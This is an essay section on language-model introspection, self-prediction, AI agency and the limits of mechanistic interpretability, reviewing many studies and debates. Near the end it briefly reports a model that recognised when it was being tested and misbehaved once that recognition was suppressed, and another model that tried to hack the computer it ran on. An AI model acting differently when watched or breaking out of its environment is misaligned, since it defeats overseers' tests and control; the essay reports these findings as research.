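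Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the network from detecting it. Naming is also less impressive, since a model with "bread" added to its activity is likely to say "bread" anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something is wrong but cannot reliably identify what it is.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models report injected thoughts only when their internal activity has been changed. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had matched Lindsey's results, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "someone altered the prompt" as a third answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds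 of interference apart. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and Opus 4.1 might have done better.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its total activity passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. They want evidence that a model has a separate process that represents the model's ordinary processing. This standard is stricter than the minimal definition of a self-model, but it is reasonable for introspection.

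A language model may need little to report a disturbance in its own activity. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave a model nine short sentences, disturbed its activity at one of them and asked which. Early in training, the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent, but a simple classifier that read its activity at the end of the text located the disturbance 98.3 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 37 per cent of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. By the end of general training, the model itself answered correctly in 89.6 per cent of cases.

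A disturbance therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any training, and the model later learns to report it. Rubin and colleagues rightly do not take this to rule out introspection, but success at this task is weak evidence that a model could report how it adds two numbers or why it refused a loan.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It finds that before models answer, they process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it. It interprets this as a functional kind of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes testing whether a model's decision and its report about that decision come from the same internal computation, which could settle some of these disputes.

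### When the prediction becomes part of the input

A language model's own words become part of the text it continues, so when it writes down a prediction of its behaviour, that prediction is added to the input that produces the behaviour. Even a model with perfect access to itself would face this difficulty.

Suppose a user tells a model, "Predict whether your next word will be 'red' or 'green', then write the other one." A model that follows this instruction makes its own prediction false, just as the box with two lights does. A second copy of the model, shown the exchange in a separate conversation, can still predict the answer correctly.

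Usually the effect works the other way, and making a prediction helps it come true. A model that has written "I'll answer in French" becomes more likely to answer in French. This is useful for keeping promises, but it makes a correct prediction poor evidence of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the prediction in one conversation and observing the behaviour in another.

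The effect can also change a habit gradually. A customer-service model might estimate how often it wrongly gives refunds to people who insist. Its operator adds the estimate to its instructions, and the higher the figure, the more careful the model becomes. Like Simon's pollster, the model has to allow for the effect of its own figure, so its estimate would need to account for both its current behavior and how that behavior changes when it reads about itself.

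Blandfort and Pawar trained language models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict themselves better, but the training also changed their behaviour, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before training. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so one round of training was nearly enough, while Llama's changed about five times as much.

A model could try to avoid these effects by rehearsing. To predict what it would name the hero of a story, it could write the story first and then report the name. But the rehearsal takes as much work as the task itself, and if the model picks its words with some randomness, the hero may have a different name in the second story. If the rehearsal stays in the model's context, the model will probably copy it when it writes the second story.

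### Representing oneself, using it, and choosing

"The model knows itself" can mean that the model represents itself or that it uses that representation. People often also claim that it chooses what to do. These three claims need different evidence.

The first requires only that the model's activity carry information about the model, and Rubin and colleagues' classifier shows how easily that happens. Early in training, the classifier could read the location of the disturbance from the model's activity, but the model did not use that information in its answers. It therefore had no self-model in the minimal sense, which requires a system to use the representation in producing its behaviour.

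Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence of use. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activity before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude seems to have checked the word against a trace of its earlier state. Lindsey cautions that the mechanisms behind his results may be shallow and narrowly specialized, and here a simple comparison between the word and the earlier activity might be enough to explain the result.

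On the minimal definition, a model can have both a self-model and a theory of AI behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that models have only the theory. A new employee who knows his duties only from the staff handbook may still act on what he learns from it about himself, and he may be wrong where he differs from the typical employee. Similarly, a model is using a self-model when it declines a task because it believes assistants like itself can't do it, even if that belief came from text about other systems and is false in its own case.

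The claim about choice does not depend on either of the others, at least on the accounts of Dennett and List. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025), the philosopher Frank Martela uses their conditions to assess whether systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act have "functional free will". His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional military drone. He finds that both have goals, real alternatives and control over their actions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that to understand and predict such agents, "we need to assume they have free will".

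This is convincing for Voyager, though only to a point. If Voyager has a stone pickaxe and its goal is to get an iron one, someone who treats it as an agent can predict that it will look for iron ore. Someone with only its weights would need an enormous calculation to predict anything. If its inventory wrongly showed that it already had the iron, it should skip the search. This kind of dependence on goals and represented options distinguishes a chooser from a roulette wheel. The drone example adds less support because the drone is fictional, so its author can simply stipulate that it meets the conditions.

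Language-model agents need an initial prompt from a human, so a sceptic may say that their goals aren't their own. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) accepts the need for a prompt, but notes that these systems can then finish tasks with little or no human help. It also says there is a case for calling a group of simulated characters genuine agents within their simulated world. A language model ran the characters, each with its own memories and plans, but they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory, remembered only part of an event or invented details. These faults make the characters less dependable, though they don't show that the characters fail to choose, since a person who goes to the wrong café because she misremembers the arrangement has still chosen to go there.

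A more serious objection is that the standard is too easy to meet. Dennett counts a system as an agent if treating it as one is the best way to predict it, and a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word easily meets List's further requirement that an agent have alternatives. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, claims only that a system that passes has free will in a "pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense". This leaves open whether the system is conscious, and it would not satisfy van Inwagen, who would ask whether the system could have done otherwise with the same weights, input and random numbers.

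Some of the three claims can be true of an agent while others are false. Suppose a travel-booking agent picks the coach over the train because the user's budget is £40. If the budget were £100, it would pick the train, so it chooses in the minimal sense. When asked how it decides, it answers that it compares every option, but it actually takes the first one that fits. A typical travel assistant would give the same answer. The agent also keeps a file of its past bookings, which shows that it often confuses 3 April with 4 March. Because of this record, it now checks every date twice. The file is a self-model that the agent uses, and anyone can test this by deleting the file and seeing whether the double-checking stops. Another model could learn just as much by reading the file, so the agent has no privileged access to what it contains.

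## The argument that large language models cannot be fully explained

Each explanation of a language model so far has covered a small part of what the model does, such as one sum, one loan decision or one planted rule. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no explanation can cover everything a model does. In Cheng's view, the capabilities that make these models valuable are exactly the ones that no set of human-readable rules can capture.

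### A proof by contradiction

Cheng assumes that a full explanation exists and tries to derive something impossible:

1. Suppose someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
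5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts step 2.

Expert systems were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". The systems did well in some narrow fields and failed elsewhere. Cheng attributes the failures to experts knowing more than they can put into words, and illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best cut at any moment depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and much else, and each of these affects the others.

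The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, including rules nobody has written yet, but in step 4 it means only the systems engineers actually built. The failure of those systems shows that interviewing experts is a poor way to find the rules, but it doesn't show that no such rules exist. For example, Nanda and colleagues examined a trained network and found that it adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines, a method no mathematician would have described to an interviewer.

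A language model is a counterexample to step 4 if "human-readable" applies to rules one at a time. Its weights, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, form a set of rules that gives the model's exact output for every input. Anyone can read a single rule, such as "multiply 0.13 by 2.4 and add the result to this total". Cheng can reply that nobody could make sense of billions of them. But then the claim is about length, and Cheng has to show that no account short enough for a person to follow covers everything the model does. That is plausible, and Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem supports the claim much better than the history of expert systems does.

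Even that theorem does not show that the unexplained part is the valuable part. A simple explanation might fail only on strings of gibberish. Some behaviour that is hard to explain also has no value, such as Gemma's errors on a function with inputs called `max` and `min`.

Cheng also gives a deeper reason, representation mismatch. Cheng argues that words, logic and formulas consist of separate symbols, whereas the quantities in a network vary continuously and all influence one another, so describing a network is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. But short formulas often describe continuous quantities that depend on one another. For example, two short equations state how a pendulum's speed determines the change in its angle and how its angle determines the change in its speed. A language model also runs on a digital computer, which stores every weight with a limited number of digits.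 The model therefore consists of separate symbols too, and it is difficult to describe because there are so many of them.

### Must an explanation reproduce everything?

Step 2 is the weakest premise. A mechanic who traces a stalling engine to a blocked fuel filter has explained why the car stalls, though she cannot predict everything the car will do.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat explanation as a matter of degree. For them, an explanation is a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output, and they measure how much the rule reduces uncertainty:

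information gained = H(output) − H(output, given the rule's prediction).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a model gives one of eight equally likely answers, H is 3 bits. A rule that narrows the answer to four possibilities leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a rule that copies the model provides all 3 bits. Holtzman and colleagues call this copy "degenerate" because it scores perfectly but does not help explain the model. They look for rules that are both informative and short.

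Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and practical value, and objects only to the pursuit of a complete one. Cheng denies that a human could follow one account of everything a large language model does. This doesn't rule out a "full explanation" in two other senses, since the weights and the input are sufficient to determine the model's output probabilities, and the company that trained the model has both.

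### Gödel's theorem and self-explanation

Cheng argues that a language model could not provide the explanation that people are unable to give, on the ground that Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system "cannot fully describe itself from within".

But Gödel's theorem concerns consistent formal systems, and it limits what they can prove, not what they can describe. His proof even depends on self-description, since the formula G can refer to its own lack of a proof only because the system can express in numbers what a proof is.

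Programs can describe themselves completely. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own full text without reading it from a file. Printing a text is not explaining it, but quines show that self-reference alone does not prevent a complete self-description. A language model is also not a consistent set of axioms, because it produces both true and false sentences and sometimes contradicts itself.

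Limits of this general kind do exist, but they are narrower. If a model is instructed to write a different word from the one it predicts it will write next, and it follows that instruction, its prediction will be wrong. This rules out one correct prediction in one conversation, and doesn't affect whether the model could describe how it adds numbers.

Cheng also rejects two other ways to explain a model. Cheng argues that a larger model cannot do it, because the larger model would itself need explaining, and so on without end. In Cheng's view, people cannot do it either, because they cannot fully explain their own brains. But people can check an explanation without understanding its source. A proof checker can verify an argument from a system that nobody understands, and researchers can test a proposed circuit by suppressing part of it. A surgeon can also explain how a heart valve works without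 knowing how her own brain works.

### Size, markets and lost detail

A better argument is based on how much a reader can absorb. Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how long a useful explanation can be. Model size has no such limit, and as models grow, an explanation of the same length has to leave out more. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare the terabytes taken up by an advanced model's weights with the less than a kilobyte taken up by a paragraph, a ratio of more than a billion to one.

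This argument is convincing about explaining a whole model with a single account, but less so about explaining a single answer, because the part of the model that matters to one answer need not grow with the rest. Sarkar himself thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled has explained herself satisfactorily without any psychoanalysis, because it was clear from her manager's question what kind of answer would do.

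Sarkar adds that the weights do not explain why the model came to have them. He compares leaving out the training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley. He estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

Some writers on AI policy compare neural networks with markets. The economist Friedrich Hayek described a market as a spontaneous order, an organized system that nobody designed. Its prices result from the separate decisions of millions of people. Engineers likewise choose a training procedure but not the mechanisms it produces, and training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand it. The strongest version of the argument is that nobody should expect those mechanisms to match existing human concepts. Cheng reports that Wolfram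 goes further, arguing that requiring networks to be understandable would cut them off from the power of computationally irreducible processes.

The comparison is a good reason not to expect a tidy explanation of a whole model, but it does not rule out explaining parts of one well. Biologists can explain how the heart pumps even though nobody designed it, and economists can explain why a frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee without knowing every buyer. Researchers can also copy a network, change one component and run it again, which no economist can do with a market. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues from irreducibility that studying an AI agent's internal details will rarely let us predict what it does in the world, but it still allows that coarse-grained models may predict this within a limited scope.

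David Krakauer, who leads the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, sees a trade-off between prediction and understanding. The models that best predict a complex system track too many variables for anyone to grasp, while the theories people can grasp leave out details needed for accurate predictions. A language model predicts the next word far better than any grammar book, but people learn more from the grammar book about why sentences have the form they do. The trade-off is common, but it depends on how much one wants to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld's rule for Rule 146 in blocks of three is easy to understand and makes perfect predictions because it does not cover the narrower patterns.

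### What a mechanistic explanation has to do

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a standard that an explanation can meet without covering everything. A mechanistic explanation of a neural network has to be:

- **Model-level**: it concerns the network itself and not the product built around it.
- **Ontic**: it refers to things that are really in the network, not to fictions that happen to give good forecasts.
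- **Causal-mechanistic**: it goes from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable**: an experiment could show that it is wrong.

Such an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer for a stated range of inputs. Column addition gives the same answer to 36 + 59 as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by different steps, so it does not faithfully explain how the model adds.

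Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains one ideal explanation for researchers to match. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of acceptable explanations for a tiny XOR network, which suggests that existing tests often cannot identify the ideal one. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed whether researchers should expect a unique description as an open question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe limits of mechanistic explanations. How precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since someone who wants to roughly steer a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Researchers' assumptions also affect what they find. Those who use a sparse autoencoder, for example, assume that only a few features are active at once and that their effects simply add up.

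The restriction to models matters more as companies build larger systems around them. Such a system adds a way of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, and often tools, stored files and other models. The travel agent checks every date twice because of a file of past bookings, so an account of its weights alone would leave out the reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare groups of AI agents to flocks of birds, which are hard to understand by studying one bird.

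The project could still fail if networks rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but which no human could grasp. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as written notes, and its weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and say that interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes the weak one. Cheng's conclusion conflicts with the strong form, and neither has been proved.

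### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how well an explanation accounts for a model's behavior. Anyone can prove a small model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove almost as strong a result with far less calculation.

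Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much as 40. Inputs such as 62, 62, 62, 63 are harder because the three smaller numbers together get almost as much attention as the largest.

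Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, from which the rest follow | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

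The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much looser. (The models are equally accurate in every row. Only what the proof can establish changes.)

The shorter proofs guarantee so much less because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each simplification leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These mostly do no harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for their worst possible combination unless someone can show that it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplifications were closer to the model's real workings gave better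 guarantees.

Researchers can also use the method to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a cube. For one network, an earlier explanation supported a guarantee of 0 per cent and a new one supported 100 per cent.

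Nobody has yet extended these guarantees to a language model. People had to devise each proof by hand until *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) showed how to derive one from a crosscoder, a tool that splits a network's activity at many layers into a shared set of features. The errors are small enough to give a useful guarantee about a single layer, but not about a whole model, even a small one with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Gross and colleagues had suggested estimating what typically happens instead of guarding against the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, took this approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Its method estimates a simple network's average output without running the network on sample inputs. So far it works for untrained networks, whose weights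 are random.

### What researchers now aim for

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers that a decade of work had produced almost nothing of lasting use. Their examples included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a network but barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but this pattern did not hold in a different collection of texts. A months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model found components that seemed to perform a task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

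Hendrycks and Hiscott use "full explanation" to mean a detailed account of how a model works that a person can hold in mind. They think that compressing a model this far loses the rare cases in which its behaviour is most likely to be dangerous. They would study patterns across many neurons, such as those linked to honesty, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. Their point about rare cases is strong, but their verdict on interpretability research's record is too harsh. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, lists practical successes, including a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier.

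Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to share some of these doubts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reviews a year the team spent largely on sparse autoencoders. The team had measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity without knowing how much a better score mattered. It had also expected classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now picks tasks on which success is easy to recognize, and takes as its example a case from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that was good at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers could subtract the internal pattern associated with detecting a test without a complete account of the model, and when they did, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

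Wiblin interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, for the 80,000 Hours podcast and reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The team says only that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, and does not rule it out.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works cannot tell when it will break again. He admits he has no watertight definition of full understanding, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures. He still sees progress, because explanations have become smaller. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons,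 although only in models it trained to have few connections. He hopes to reach a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full human understanding" could mean. If it means that one person knows everything about a model, it is impossible, because a model contains too much detail. It might instead mean that a person could answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. The commenter thought this was impossible too, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle when they could not rule out that small irregularities would add up. A person could still look for answers supported by good but inconclusive evidence, but the commenter saw little difference between that and the pragmatic approach.

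The argument continued in 2026. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks favors work that scores well over work that produces understanding. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that researchers gave up on finding one complete technique and that the field revived with several partial ones. It also describes an experiment that both sides could cite. Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when its model Claude Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it also used them to recognize actions it should avoid. A fuller account of how the model used the features would have predicted this result, but the researchers discovered it by experiment without such an account.
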